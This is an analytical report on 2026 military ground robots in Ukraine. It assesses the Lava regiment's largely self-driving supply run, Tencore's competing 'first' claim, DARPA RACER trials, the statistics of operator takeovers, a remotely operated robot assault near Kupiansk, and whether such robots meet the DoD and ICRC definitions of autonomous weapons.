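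A crew could avoid a separate scanning trip by mounting the lidar on a robot that is already making a delivery. Supply robots with their own lidar could update the map each time they drive the route. Aerial drones can map open ground without putting a ground robot at risk, but tree crowns hide the track beneath them. It is unknown how many times Lava used its map, or whether the scanning robot delivered anything.

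### Apex.AI and Farsight Vision

The October reports name one supplier, Apex.AI, which Militarnyi says is developing the software for the project. They differ from later coverage on where the company comes from. Auto24 calls it international, and InternetUA calls it German. *About Apex.AI*, a page on the company's own site, lists its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and offices in Berlin, Munich, Stuttgart, Sweden, Japan and South Korea, so it is an American company with a substantial German presence. German staff may have worked with the regiment, which would explain why it was called German, but no report confirms this.

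Apex.AI mainly makes base software for vehicles, the layer between the computer hardware and the driving programs. It builds on open-source projects such as ROS, a widely used toolkit that lets a robot's programs exchange data. The company's defence page, *The software platform for AI-enabled defense systems*, advertises software that runs AI models on small military computers with predictable timing. Timing is important because if the program that recognises obstacles stalls for half a second, a robot moving at 10 km/h travels 1.4 m without detecting them.

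Another product records everything that happens on a vehicle and replays it with the same timing. Engineers could use it to find out why a robot stopped in front of a bush, then test a new version of the software on the same recording. The page mentions autonomous driving functions but does not describe a finished off-road driving program, and it mentions neither Ukraine nor Lava. Apex.AI may have written the recognition and path planning for this project itself, or it may have provided the base that others built them on.

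Only InternetUA names a second supplier, the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision, and it doesn't say what Farsight contributed. The company's FSV Platform produces 3D models of terrain, so Farsight most likely supplied the route model, though this is a guess.

On 5 October, about three weeks before the regiment announced the run, Farsight presented a navigation module for ground robots. Sudolsky (2026), in *Farsight Vision unveils navigation module for UGVs*, reports that it includes a laser sensor and connects to the FSV Platform. Сергієнко (2026), in *Farsight Vision представляє новий навігаційний модуль, що дозволяє НРК орієнтуватися на місцевості*, writes that the module locates the robot, even without satellite navigation, by comparing the sensor's data with a 3D model made in advance. As the robot moves, the module adds new points to the model. The operator sees slopes, pits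 and ledges in three dimensions and can judge whether the robot will get past them.

No published account places the module that Serhiienko describes on Lava's robot, although it sounds very much like the system used there. The module helps an operator who is still steering. Farsight's chief executive, Viktoriia Yaremchuk, presented autonomous return after a lost link as a goal for the end of the year, at first over a few kilometres and later over 30 to 40. If Farsight's product could not yet do this in early October, other software must have steered Lava's robot for 18.6 km that month, though the module could still have handled localisation.

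According to InternetUA, the regiment also plans to test similar technology from Ukrainian companies.

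## The Achilles brigade's August mission and the claim to be first

An autonomous ground robot mission by the 429th Achilles brigade, a Ukrainian drone unit, probably took place before the Lava regiment's run. In late August 2026, the brigade sent out ground robots fitted with AI Kit, an autonomous driving module from the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore. Tencore told Militarnyi that the route took 17 hours. On 30 November, two days after the second round of reports about Lava began, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported Tencore's claim that the August mission was the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots.

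Tencore had been less certain earlier that month. In an interview published on 11 November in Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), its chief executive, Maksym Vasylchenko, said the first combat mission with AI Kit had taken place in the summer and was "possibly the first of its kind in the world". Katola points out that Tencore named no unit. Nothing published in the 19 days between the interview and the announcement explains why the company stopped qualifying its claim. The headlines about Lava may have prompted the change, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

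The interview and the announcement most likely concern the same mission, since both describe a first and both place it in the summer. Vasylchenko mentioned praise from the commander of an unmanned systems regiment, although Achilles is a brigade. He may have used the old name, since Achilles was a regiment in 2025.

Vasylchenko said the company had kept quiet because the mission was covert and it did not want the enemy to learn about the new capability in advance. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Tencore had advertised AI Kit's main functions in July, though it would still have made sense to keep the unit, place and route secret.

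### Tencore and the TerMIT

Tencore began in February 2024 as a team of mechanical engineers and built its first ten TerMIT robots within a month, according to dev.ua's *2025 is the year of the NRC*. Levytska (2025) reported in *Ukrainian company Tencore has delivered over 2,000 ground drones to troops* that Vasylchenko put deliveries for 2025 at more than 2,000 robots. By July 2026 the total had passed 4,000, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*.

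The TerMIT is a low, tracked cart. The Defence Ministry, quoted in Odessa Journal, says it can cross trenches and steep slopes and cover dozens of kilometres on one charge. ITKeyMedia's *Tencore raises USD 3.74M from MITS Capital via Diia City* lists a load of 300 kg, a top speed of about 10 km/h and a price of around $12,000. Crews can mount a machine gun or a grenade launcher on it, but Tencore's co-founder Roman Tkachenko told Rozouvan that only "a very small number" of the company's robots serve in combat roles. The August robots may therefore have carried supplies, but Tencore has not disclosed their load or task.

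AI Kit is an add-on for such robots, which fits the Ukrainian preference for separate modules that CSIS describes. When Vasylchenko spoke to Militarnyi, combat units had received just over 20 first-version kits, and Tencore was preparing another 210. Even with that batch, there would be kits for less than 6% of the robots the company had delivered by July.

### How AI Kit drives off-road

Lava's robot followed a 3D model of the route that another robot had made. Tencore doesn't mention such a model in its description of AI Kit. Militarnyi reports that when off-road, the system looks for a path or tracks left by other vehicles. It then assesses whether the ground is passable, and a set of rules determines whether the robot continues and what it does if it can't.

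Following tracks is sensible because if a vehicle has recently driven somewhere, the ground was firm enough to carry it and its path was probably clear of mines at the time. The robot doesn't need another robot to scan the route ahead, or a map that shelling could make outdated. But the enemy can see the tracks too, and may mine them or wait beside them. Tracks also fork, and the freshest ones don't necessarily lead to the right trench. To choose between them, the robot has to know roughly where it is, which normally requires satellite navigation or help from the operator.

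The system treats both a fallen tree and a damaged vehicle as obstacles, assessing their size and nature without identifying the exact object. For a trunk across the track, it would be enough to know how high the trunk is, whether it is solid and how wide a gap remains beside it. This simplifies development, since engineers don't need labelled pictures of every kind of wreck. Assessing an obstacle's nature is the difficult part, because a system that considered size alone would stop for tall grass, a problem that systems like Lava's also have.

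At night and in bad weather, the robot detects obstacles with a thermal camera, which registers differences in temperature. Engines and people stand out clearly in its images, but a log or a shell hole may not, particularly around dawn and dusk, when objects and the ground can briefly reach about the same temperature. Ukraine has about 13 and a half hours of daylight in late August, so if the 17 hours were continuous, they must have included at least three hours of darkness and at least one dawn or dusk. The mission would then have covered a wider range of light than a short daytime demonstration, but Tencore has not said how much of the driving took place in the dark.

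### What happens when the link fails

Tencore has described AI Kit's response to a lost link in several ways. At the July launch, the company said the robot could keep moving on a badly degraded connection and would turn around and retrace its route if the connection broke completely, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українська Tencore випустила АІ-модуль для наземних роботизованих комплексів*. In October, InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) reported that the robot could either return to base or continue along its route. In November, Vasylchenko told Militarnyi that users mainly relied on the kit when they lost both the signal and positioning data, and that the robot then carried on with its mission.

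On 2 December, however, Militarnyi reported that Tencore was still working on robots that could continue without operator input, communications or GPS. According to the company, most of the missions units have requested require this capability.

The statements are compatible if the kit can currently handle short gaps but not whole missions. Vasylchenko did say the robot follows preset rules because nobody can predict where on the route the link will fail. He may also have been describing a newer version than the one in use. Otherwise, his November account overstated what the kit could do. In any of these cases, the August mission is weak evidence that the robots can drive in complete isolation. If Tencore was still developing that ability in December, the robots probably had an operator, a data link or satellite navigation for at least part of the 17 hours.

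Suppose a robot loses its link 12 km into a 15 km delivery. If it turns back immediately, it has to drive 12 km over ground it has just crossed. If it makes the delivery before returning, it has to drive 18 km, the first 3 km over ground it hasn't yet crossed on this trip. Turning back therefore gives the robot a better chance of surviving, but the soldiers at the position don't get their water.

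The November interview took its headline from Vasylchenko's statement that, by the regimental commander's statistics, AI Kit had helped save more than 30% of the "assets" and ensure that missions were completed. He did not say 30% of what. If the kit prevents 30% of losses, and a robot without it has a one-in-four chance of being lost on each mission, the risk falls to 17.5%. The average robot would then last 5.7 missions instead of four, a worthwhile gain for a machine costing $12,000. But with just over 20 kits spread among several users, one commander's figures can cover only a few robots, and the chance survival of two or three would change the percentage considerably. The figure also reached the public through the company that sells the kit.

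### Distance and takeovers

Tencore has not published the length of the August route or how many kilometres an operator drove. Vasylchenko said only that the robot "covered the required distance". He spoke of one robot, whereas Militarnyi uses the plural, so the number of vehicles is also unclear.

The missing distance can't be inferred from the duration. A "17-hour route" could mean 170 km if the TerMIT drove at its top speed of 10 km/h throughout, though that is far more than the "dozens of kilometres" that the Defence Ministry gives for one charge. It could also mean 20 km at an average of only 1.2 km/h.

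The robots may have stopped for long periods during the 17-hour mission. ITKeyMedia puts the TerMIT's endurance at up to 12 hours, and Tencore told Militarnyi that a robot uses little power in standby and most when it carries a heavy load. Perhaps the robots waited under cover for hours while enemy drones were nearby. A larger battery or a battery change on the way would also explain the difference, and the endurance figure may be for an older model.

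The missing takeover figure matters more for judging autonomy than the missing distance. Lava's operator drove 1.4 km out of 20. If the Achilles operators drove half their route, most people would call the mission assisted by AI rather than controlled by it. Tencore presumably has this figure or could calculate it from the robots' logs, and publishing it would settle the point.

### Earlier candidates

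Of the vehicles at the front before August, the Lancer has the strongest claim to have driven itself there. It is an all-terrain vehicle that the American company Forterra equips with its AutoDrive software. Forterra (2026) disclosed on 7 July that it had supplied 105 "autonomous" Lancers to support Ukraine's forces, and that they had driven more than 2,500 miles (about 4,000 km) and completed more than 1,100 missions, including 52 casualty evacuations. The Next Web (2026) dates their arrival to October 2025, ten months before the Achilles mission.

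If a Lancer drove itself on even one of those missions, Tencore's claim to the first run would fail. But Forterra's announcement does not give AutoDrive's share of the driving. Live in the Future's *Forterra Sent 105 'Autonomous' Vehicles Into Ukrainian Combat* states in its headline that soldiers were still steering the Lancers by remote control after 1,100 missions. The vehicles were evidently built to drive themselves, but the public evidence suggests that they mostly did not do so at the front. Their trips also averaged under 4 km, about a fifth of the distance Lava's robot drove by itself.

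The other recent candidates are weaker:

- **UGV Robotics.** The title of an interview that RBC-Ukraine published on 2 July credits this Ukrainian company's robots with a built-in autopilot. The AI that its director, Petro Leontiev, explains there belongs to a gun turret. It detects and tracks drones, while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to fire. Leontiev also calls Starlink the main element that allows his ground robots to work, which sounds more like remote control. An autopilot could have driven a robot in combat before August, but he gives no example of such a mission.
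- **Kuryer.** This Russian robot "can reportedly operate autonomously for five hours", writes DroneXL (2026), in an article based on a BBC report from March. The phrase probably refers to the battery. In Russian and Ukrainian, the word for autonomy is also the ordinary word for how long a machine runs on one charge, and five hours would be a normal figure for that. DroneXL mentions no mission on which a Kuryer steered itself.
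- **Ukraine's armed robots.** The same article claims that these could already navigate terrain autonomously in March. RAND found a month later that Ukrainian forces did not yet use autonomy for driving, and DroneXL names no mission here either. It adds that the manufacturer DevDroid was still developing a way for its robots to come home after losing the link.
- **Quantum Systems.** In July this German company announced a contract for ten ground robots and ten trucks with its autonomy kit for Ukraine's National Guard. It gave no delivery dates, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Quantum Systems to deliver UGVs and unmanned trucks to Ukraine's National Guard*, so the contract is no evidence of an earlier run.

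Older cases from other wars are harder to dismiss. In the late 2000s Israel's army began patrolling the Gaza border with the Guardium, an uncrewed vehicle designed to follow programmed routes. Around 2012 the US Army tried out Lockheed Martin's Squad Mission Support System with troops in Afghanistan. It was a six-wheeled load carrier that could follow a soldier or drive along satellite waypoints. As worded, Tencore's announcement covers any "military operation" with AI-controlled ground robots, and nobody has defined how much AI that requires. Tencore could reasonably object that following waypoints is not AI, and that a border patrol or a trial with troops is not a combat mission, but its announcement does not include those distinctions.

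### What "first" would have to mean

Lava and Tencore can both be first if they mean different things by the word.

| Meaning | Evidence needed | Best-supported candidate |
|---|---|---|
| First run | A date and proof that software did the steering | Achilles (late August) is ahead of Lava (probably October), but a Lancer may have been earlier |
| First announcement | The date of publication | Forterra (7 July) for autonomous vehicles in combat generally, Lava (28 October) for one specific run |
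| First to cover a given distance | The kilometres that software drove | Lava, with 18.6 km; no comparable figure for Achilles or the Lancers |
| First with a published autonomous share | The share driven by software | Lava, with 93% |

The reported dates put Achilles's mission before Lava's. Most readers will take "first" to mean earliest, and Lava can't claim that unless its run took place much earlier than the reports suggest. But the August date comes from Tencore, which published it only after Lava had announced its run. A dated log or confirmation from the Achilles brigade would make the evidence for that date much stronger.

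Lava has the better claim to have announced a specific run first. On 28 October it gave a route length, a region and a takeover figure, two weeks before Vasylchenko mentioned his company's summer mission and a month before Tencore claimed its own "world's first". Forterra made an announcement earlier, but it was about a fleet rather than a specific run that anyone could assess.

Lava's claim is stronger under the last two meanings partly because it published more. No comparable figures have emerged for any earlier combat mission. If Tencore released its logs, Achilles might take the record for distance, since a 17-hour mission could easily have covered more than 20 km, but it could not become the first with a published share, because Lava has already published one.

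The evidence therefore doesn't justify calling either mission the "world's first" without qualification. At most, it supports calling Lava's mission the first combat supply run with a published figure for how much of the way the robot drove itself. It also indicates that Achilles ran an earlier mission on which AI did an unknown part of the driving.

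## Measured trials of off-road driving

Lava's 93% figure is hard to judge without results from other vehicles. DARPA, the US defence research agency, designed the trials in its RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) to measure how well vehicles drive themselves off-road, so they offer the most useful comparison. The programme began in 2021 and was nearly over in January 2026. In smaller experiments, robotics researchers have counted every time a person had to take control.

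### RACER's vehicles and courses

Earlier American military vehicles averaged no more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) when driving themselves over complex terrain, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research proposals. DARPA wanted speed to depend only on the sensors, the vehicle's mechanics and safety, and no longer on the software. Its benchmark was the M1 Abrams tank. Programme manager Stuart Young gave AFCEA, an association for military electronics and communications, an estimate of about 28 km/h for the tank's average speed.

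DARPA also set targets for interventions, the engineers' term for takeovers. In the first phase, it hoped for an average of 18 km/h with at most one intervention every 2 km. The second-phase targets were 29 km/h and one intervention every 10 km. The teams received waypoints and a destination but could not use maps from earlier runs. Lava's robot had an easier task in this respect because its route had been scanned.

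Every team got the same vehicle, which made it possible to compare the software. It was a Polaris off-road buggy weighing just under 2 tonnes, and its sensors collected four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA (2022). DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) summarises the first experiment. By the fourth, the courses were longer and the buggies faster:

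| Experiment | Place | Runs | Length of each run | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, March 2022 | Mojave Desert, California | More than 40 | About 3 km | Just under 32 km/h |
| Third, March 2023 | Mojave Desert, California | More than 55 | 6 to 18 km | About 40 km/h |
| Fourth, late 2023 | Military training areas in Texas | More than 30 | 5 to 16 km | 48 km/h |

The third experiment was the first with nobody on board. A safety operator followed in a chase vehicle, and the fleet of 12 covered 396 km in 24.6 hours, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* (2023). That is an average of 16 km/h, a little below the target, though the 24.6 hours may include stops.

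In Texas, the teams had never seen the terrain or any sensor data from it, and had no practice runs before the official courses. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 240 km of driving among trees, ditches and creek crossings, with equivalent results at night. These figures are now three years old, but the driving was harder than following a mapped route.

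Neither account gives the number of interventions. DARPA wrote in 2023 that the teams had reduced interventions, but outsiders can't tell whether the teams met the target of one every 2 km. The teams' own papers provide a little more detail. *RoadRunner* (2024) describes software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that drove a buggy at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) without GPS or a precise map. The University of Washington's *TerrainNet* (2023) describes a 1.1 km run through deep snow at an average of 3.2 m/s. A person had to intervene twice, mainly because the software had misjudged the vehicle's movement.

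### Army exercises in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's *RACER’s Finish Line* (2026) describes the programme's last tests. In October 2025, army engineers in Texas paired an 11-tonne tracked vehicle running RACER software with a rocket-fired explosive line that clears a path through minefields. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise in California sent the buggies on long-range reconnaissance. Young said the developers could now adapt the software to new terrain in a day instead of weeks. DARPA writes that the vehicles managed complex terrain "without human intervention", the same phrase that UNITED24 Media later used for Lava's run. DARPA does not say how far the vehicles drove or how often a human took over.

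Overland AI, which grew out of University of Washington research, has used the technology in army exercises, in a vehicle called ULTRA. US soldiers assessed a prototype in the country of Georgia in July 2025, according to Ostendorf (2025) in *U.S. Army tests innovative autonomous tactical vehicle prototype*. Four ULTRAs later joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division for a month in Louisiana. They carried supplies, scouted and looked for drones, day and night, over distances of more than 10 km, as The Defense Post's *Overland AI Ultra Vehicles Complete US Army Training* reports. Three of them drove 12 km to support the move of a command post, according to the company's account in ASDNews' *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026).

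The 12 km drive is fairly close in length to Lava's, and three vehicles completed it. But distance doesn't measure how often a soldier took over, so it can't show which system needed less help.

### Experiments that count every takeover

Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, tested a robot that, like Lava's, followed a route stored in memory. They sent a Clearpath Warthog, a common research vehicle, around a 1,277 m circuit past buildings and through grass, woods and a car park. The robot drove the circuit five times over three days with each version of the software, or about 6.4 km for each version.

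The simpler version assessed the ground by its shape alone, so it treated tall grass as an obstacle and drove only 12% of the grassy stretch by itself. The improved version used the same method until it found no way forward. It then sent lidar images to GPT-5, an AI model from OpenAI, which estimated how much power the robot would need to cross the blocked ground and how much shaking and wheel slip to expect. This raised the share of the whole circuit driven autonomously from 59.6% to 97.0%, and the robot crossed the grass without help.

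A person still had to take over three times per circuit, at a closed gate, a fallen branch and a human-shaped dummy, and the robot was right to stop each time. But the circuit took 65 minutes instead of 45, and whenever the robot got stuck it needed a connection to OpenAI's servers, which might not be available at the front.

Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, gave the same type of robot a map that their software had made from satellite images and aerial laser scans. The robot drove seven routes, 5.8 km in total, at up to 2 m/s and needed eight takeovers. On the four routes that it also drove without the map, the map cut takeovers from 14 to two. On another route, the robot met a heap of sand that was not on the map. It stopped, planned a detour and drove on by itself.

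*TravSUITE* (2026) compared four versions of the software in a faster test, driving a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a snowy 1.4 km course. The versions averaged 4.3 to 5.2 m/s and needed between one and four takeovers. Three of them hit at least one obstacle. The safety operator could take over only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle was no longer making progress, and had to hand back control once the vehicle was past the obstacle.

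| Run | Distance | Takeovers | Distance per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TerrainNet*, snow | 1.1 km | 2 | About 550 m |
| Jiao and colleagues, improved version | 1.28 km per circuit | 3 per circuit | 413 m |
| Viswanath and colleagues, with map | 5.8 km | 8 | About 730 m |
| *TravSUITE*, version without collisions | 1.4 km | 1 | About 1.4 km |
| Lava's supply run | 20 km | 1 reported | 18.6 km |

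### Why distance per intervention says more than the share

The autonomous share is the distance the software drove divided by the length of the route. Distance per intervention is the distance the software drove divided by the number of takeovers. On one circuit of Jiao and colleagues' route, the software drove 97% of 1,277 m, or 1,239 m. There were three takeovers, so the distance per intervention was 413 m.

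The share depends on both the number of takeovers and their length. An operator who drives 1.4 km of a 20 km route might do so in one stretch or in 14 stretches of 100 m, and the robot's share is 93% either way. The robot averages 18.6 km per takeover in the first case but only about 1.3 km in the second. The second operator can hardly look away from the screen, and the data link has to work 14 separate times.

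*ChairNav* (2026) tested two versions of a self-driving wheelchair's software on a 1.61 km pavement route. The versions drove for 91.8% and 93.4% of the time, but the user had to take over 55 times with the first and 28 times with the second. Takeovers can be frequent even when the share of self-driving is very high. In the off-road tests of *FLINT* (2026), one version reached 99.0%, yet the longest stretch any version drove without a takeover was 810 m.

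By this measure, Lava's run looks about 45 times better than the improved system of Jiao and colleagues. This overstates Lava's advantage, partly because its takeover was so long. Lava's operator drove 1.4 km, while an average takeover in the experiment by Jiao and colleagues lasted about 13 m. If Lava's operator had handed back control after each difficult patch, as the rule in *TravSUITE* required, the same vegetation might have counted as several takeovers. The distance per intervention is therefore informative only when operators follow similar rules, and most informative alongside the share.

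### What one takeover in 18.6 km can show

Dividing 18.6 km by one gives a precise-looking result, but the robot's true average could be very different. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to assume that takeovers occur at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution. If the robot needs a takeover every L km on average, the expected number on a run of d km is λ = d/L, and the probability of exactly k takeovers is:

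P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) provides some support for this model. It found that interventions across its forest missions generally followed a Poisson distribution.

A 95% confidence interval excludes averages that would make the observed result very unlikely. If Lava's robot needed a takeover every 3.3 km on average, the expected number on an 18.6 km run would be 5.6, and the chance of one or fewer would be 2.5%. If it needed one every 735 km on average, the chance of one or more would also be 2.5%. The run is therefore compatible with average rates from about one takeover per 3 km to one per 700 km.

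The range is so wide because the estimate rests on a single takeover. A second would have halved the result to 9.3 km, and with none the figure could not have been calculated. Robots of very different quality could produce the same run. A robot that needs help every 5 km on average would complete 18.6 km with at most one takeover in about one of nine attempts, while one that needs help every 100 km would need at least one takeover in about one of six.

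More takeovers would narrow the interval, even over a shorter distance. Under the same model, Viswanath and colleagues' eight takeovers in 5.8 km give an interval from one per 370 m to one per 1.7 km. The upper end is less than five times the lower, compared with about 220 times for Lava. If Lava made its run ten times and counted ten takeovers in 186 km, the interval would run from one per 10 km to one per 39 km.

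Even the count of one takeover is uncertain, because it comes from a photo caption in Auto24. If the operator took over three separate times to drive the 1.4 km, the interval would run from one takeover per 2 km to one per 30 km.

The Poisson model also doesn't account for where takeovers happen. On Jiao and colleagues' circuit, all three occurred among the buildings and in the woods, and none in the grass or the car park. Lava's occurred in front of dense vegetation, so the number could range from none on an open track to ten on a route with ten such thickets. The uncertainty for other routes is therefore even greater than the interval indicates.

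A run that someone chose to publish is even weaker evidence. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a day of testing on which the bicycle's best run was 242 m, about three times its median of 77 m. Someone who saw only a video of the best run would overestimate how far the bicycle typically went.

The confidence interval for a single run assumes that nobody picked the run for its result, so it does not hold if the Lava regiment published its best attempt. The number of attempts is unknown. If the regiment made ten with a robot that needed a takeover every 5 km on average, the chance that at least one attempt had no more than one takeover would be about 70%.

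### Hazards missing from the trials

RACER vehicles could drive without GPS, so they could cope with GPS jamming, but jamming can also cut the data link to the operator. In the 2023 experiment, the safety operator was in a vehicle right behind, and in most of the university experiments someone had to be able to take over at any moment. A robot in the kill zone has no chase vehicle, and it may lose contact with its operator just when it needs help.

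Mines appeared only in exercises. At African Lion 2026 in Morocco, ULTRA vehicles got past minefields, ditches and tank walls, according to the company's statements in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*. A real buried mine can destroy a robot that has driven perfectly up to that point. The operator would have little chance to intervene, so the distance per intervention would not reflect the loss.

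Nobody attacked the measured research vehicles from the air. The ULTRAs in Louisiana detected and tracked drones, but escaping a drone is harder than finding one. Young told AFCEA that detecting and avoiding enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that typically needed different sensors and algorithms. At the front, an operator may also take over from software that is driving well in order to hide the robot, and the statistics would count that takeover against the software.

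The trials come closest to covering the hazard of freshly broken ground. Their courses included ditches, and in its 2020 call DARPA asked simulation developers to include new ruts, berms and trenches. But the courses were not shelled between runs. Wet soil adds to the difficulty. In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), five of the eight interventions on a long run happened because the tyres lost grip on wet ground. Better obstacle detection would not have prevented those five.

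## The robot assault near Kupiansk and the meaning of "combat mission"

In February 2026, eight months before it announced the supply run, the Lava regiment attacked a Russian position in Kupiansk with ground robots and aerial drones. No Ukrainian soldiers were present, but people almost certainly steered the robots and fired the weapons remotely. On the supply run, software did most of the steering and nobody reported a weapon. The November headlines about an "autonomous combat mission" made it easy to confuse the two operations.

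### The attack on the house

The 2nd Khartiia Corps first revealed the assault in spring, in a video on YouTube. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces use robots to kill Russian troops in Kupiansk* (2026), published on 1 May, describes the target as a house that Russian soldiers had occupied. According to Militarnyi, a special operations company carried out the attack.

One of the ground robots was a TOR-800 with six rocket-propelled flamethrowers. Militarnyi's English text has "six rocket-propelled UGVs", probably a translation error, since a caption on a still from the video refers to flamethrowers. Khomenko mentions thermobaric munitions, which such launchers typically fire, in *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*. A thermobaric warhead scatters a cloud of fuel and ignites it. The blast spreads through rooms and around corners, so it is particularly deadly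 inside buildings.

The unit also used aerial drones with grenade launchers and others that carried explosives into the target. Militarnyi reports "hundreds of kilograms" of explosives. An ordinary FPV drone lifts only a few kilograms, so this may be the total for many drones, or it may refer to ground robots, which can carry heavy charges. According to the Lowy Institute, the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage in January of a ground robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines in an attack on soldiers in a building. Mines of that type hold about 7.5 kg of explosive each, so the robot carried about 90 kg.

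None of the three articles gives the order of the strikes or how long they took. Explosive charges may have broken open the walls before the flamethrowers fired through the gaps, but this is a guess based on the weapons used.

The unit reported that it had destroyed the position and an ammunition store and killed ten Russian soldiers. These claims come only from the corps and its regiment. A video can show hits on a house, but it can hardly show how many people died inside. Khomenko writes that the position was "cleared", which may mean only that no Russians were left, since nobody reported that Ukrainian soldiers then moved in.

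The corps did not say outright who steered the robots or fired their weapons, but it stressed that dozens of its members worked behind the scenes, including planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers. The operators most probably steered the robots by remote control. RAND found two months later that Ukrainian forces did not yet use autonomy for driving, and Lava would have had good reason to advertise robots that drove themselves into an attack. The operators most probably controlled the weapons too, since Lava would also have had good reason to advertise software that chose targets, and none of the accounts mentions any.

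### Zelensky's announcement and the attack near Lyptsi

On 13 April, before the Kupiansk assault became public, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. The Russian soldiers there surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. This was probably a different operation, because Lava reported killing the soldiers in the house and Khomenko treats the two as separate.

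Zelensky called the capture the first of its kind in the war, but Ukrainian forces had already attacked without infantry in December 2024 near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Dozens of ground robots and FPV drones took part. Some of the ground robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines. The attack destroyed Russian positions, so Zelensky's claim can still be correct if "taken" means more than "destroyed".

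CSIS found that people steered the robots near Lyptsi by remote control throughout. It concluded that no system in the war was autonomous in the sense of achieving its goals with little or no supervision in complex, unpredictable surroundings. Software helped with specific tasks, such as recognising targets or steering a drone on its final approach, while people decided whether to attack.

CSIS published its study in early 2025, so it is not direct evidence about operations in 2026. Its finding that full autonomy does not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield was over a year old when The Decoder cited it in April 2026. One possible exception to that finding is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence has called autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly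 find, select and attack targets by itself. CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation for ground robots. By autumn 2026, the missions by Lava and the Achilles brigade had made that finding out of date.

Remote-controlled armed robots have had other successes. One with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, and in January three Russian soldiers surrendered to another near Lyman, the Lowy Institute reports. But a Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Armies seldom publish videos of failed attacks, so the known assaults are a poor guide to how often they succeed.

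### A mission in combat conditions

The phrase "combat mission" can mean an attack or any mission carried out under threat from the enemy. The November headlines make sense only with the second meaning. In October, the regiment had called the run a supply mission "in combat conditions", and the later wording shortened this.

Translation may have contributed, because the Ukrainian adjective *boiovyi* ("combat") covers almost anything a unit does in the fighting. A driver who takes water to a trench under fire is also on a combat task. In English, "combat mission" more strongly suggests shooting.

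| | Assault in Kupiansk | Supply run |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | Probably October 2026 |
| Purpose | To destroy a position in a house | To deliver supplies on a 20 km route |
| Steering | Operators, most probably by remote control | Software for 18.6 km, an operator for 1.4 km |
| Weapons | Flamethrowers, grenade launchers, explosive charges | None reported |
| Decision to use force | People, most probably | No force reported |
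| Claimed result | Ten soldiers killed, position and ammunition store destroyed | Route completed |

Militarnyi and Khomenko called the assault "fully robotized" because no soldiers were on the battlefield, but the term doesn't specify who controlled the machines. The supply run is usually called "autonomous" because software did most of the steering. CSIS says Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed system, so the word alone doesn't show that software was driving.

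### Whether the supply robot is an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, as long as they don't need the operator's approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not tanks in general.

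Lava's supply robot does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Its software identifies objects so the robot can drive around them, and nobody has reported that it carried anything it could fire. The directive also explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones. The robot's load is unknown, but carrying ammunition would not make it an autonomous weapon, because it could not use the ammunition.

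The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2021 position, similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't know exactly whom or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

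The supply robot also matches what its cameras see against general categories, such as track, grass and tree, but a match makes it turn or stop rather than apply force. So the robot is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition either.

The two definitions differ more on mines. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off, while the directive excludes them. If a self-driving robot laid mines, the ICRC would be concerned with the mines, not with how the robot got there.

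What would change the classification is a weapon on board. Applied to robots with the same driving software but different equipment, the directive would give these results:

| Self-driving robot | Who selects the target | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Carries supplies, has no weapon | No target | Outside the directive |
| Carries explosives to a house that an operator has chosen | Operator | Semi-autonomous weapon |
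| Has a gun, fires only at targets an operator has chosen | Operator | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Has a gun and chooses targets, but an operator can stop it | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| Has a gun and chooses targets, with no means for an operator to stop it | Software | Autonomous weapon |

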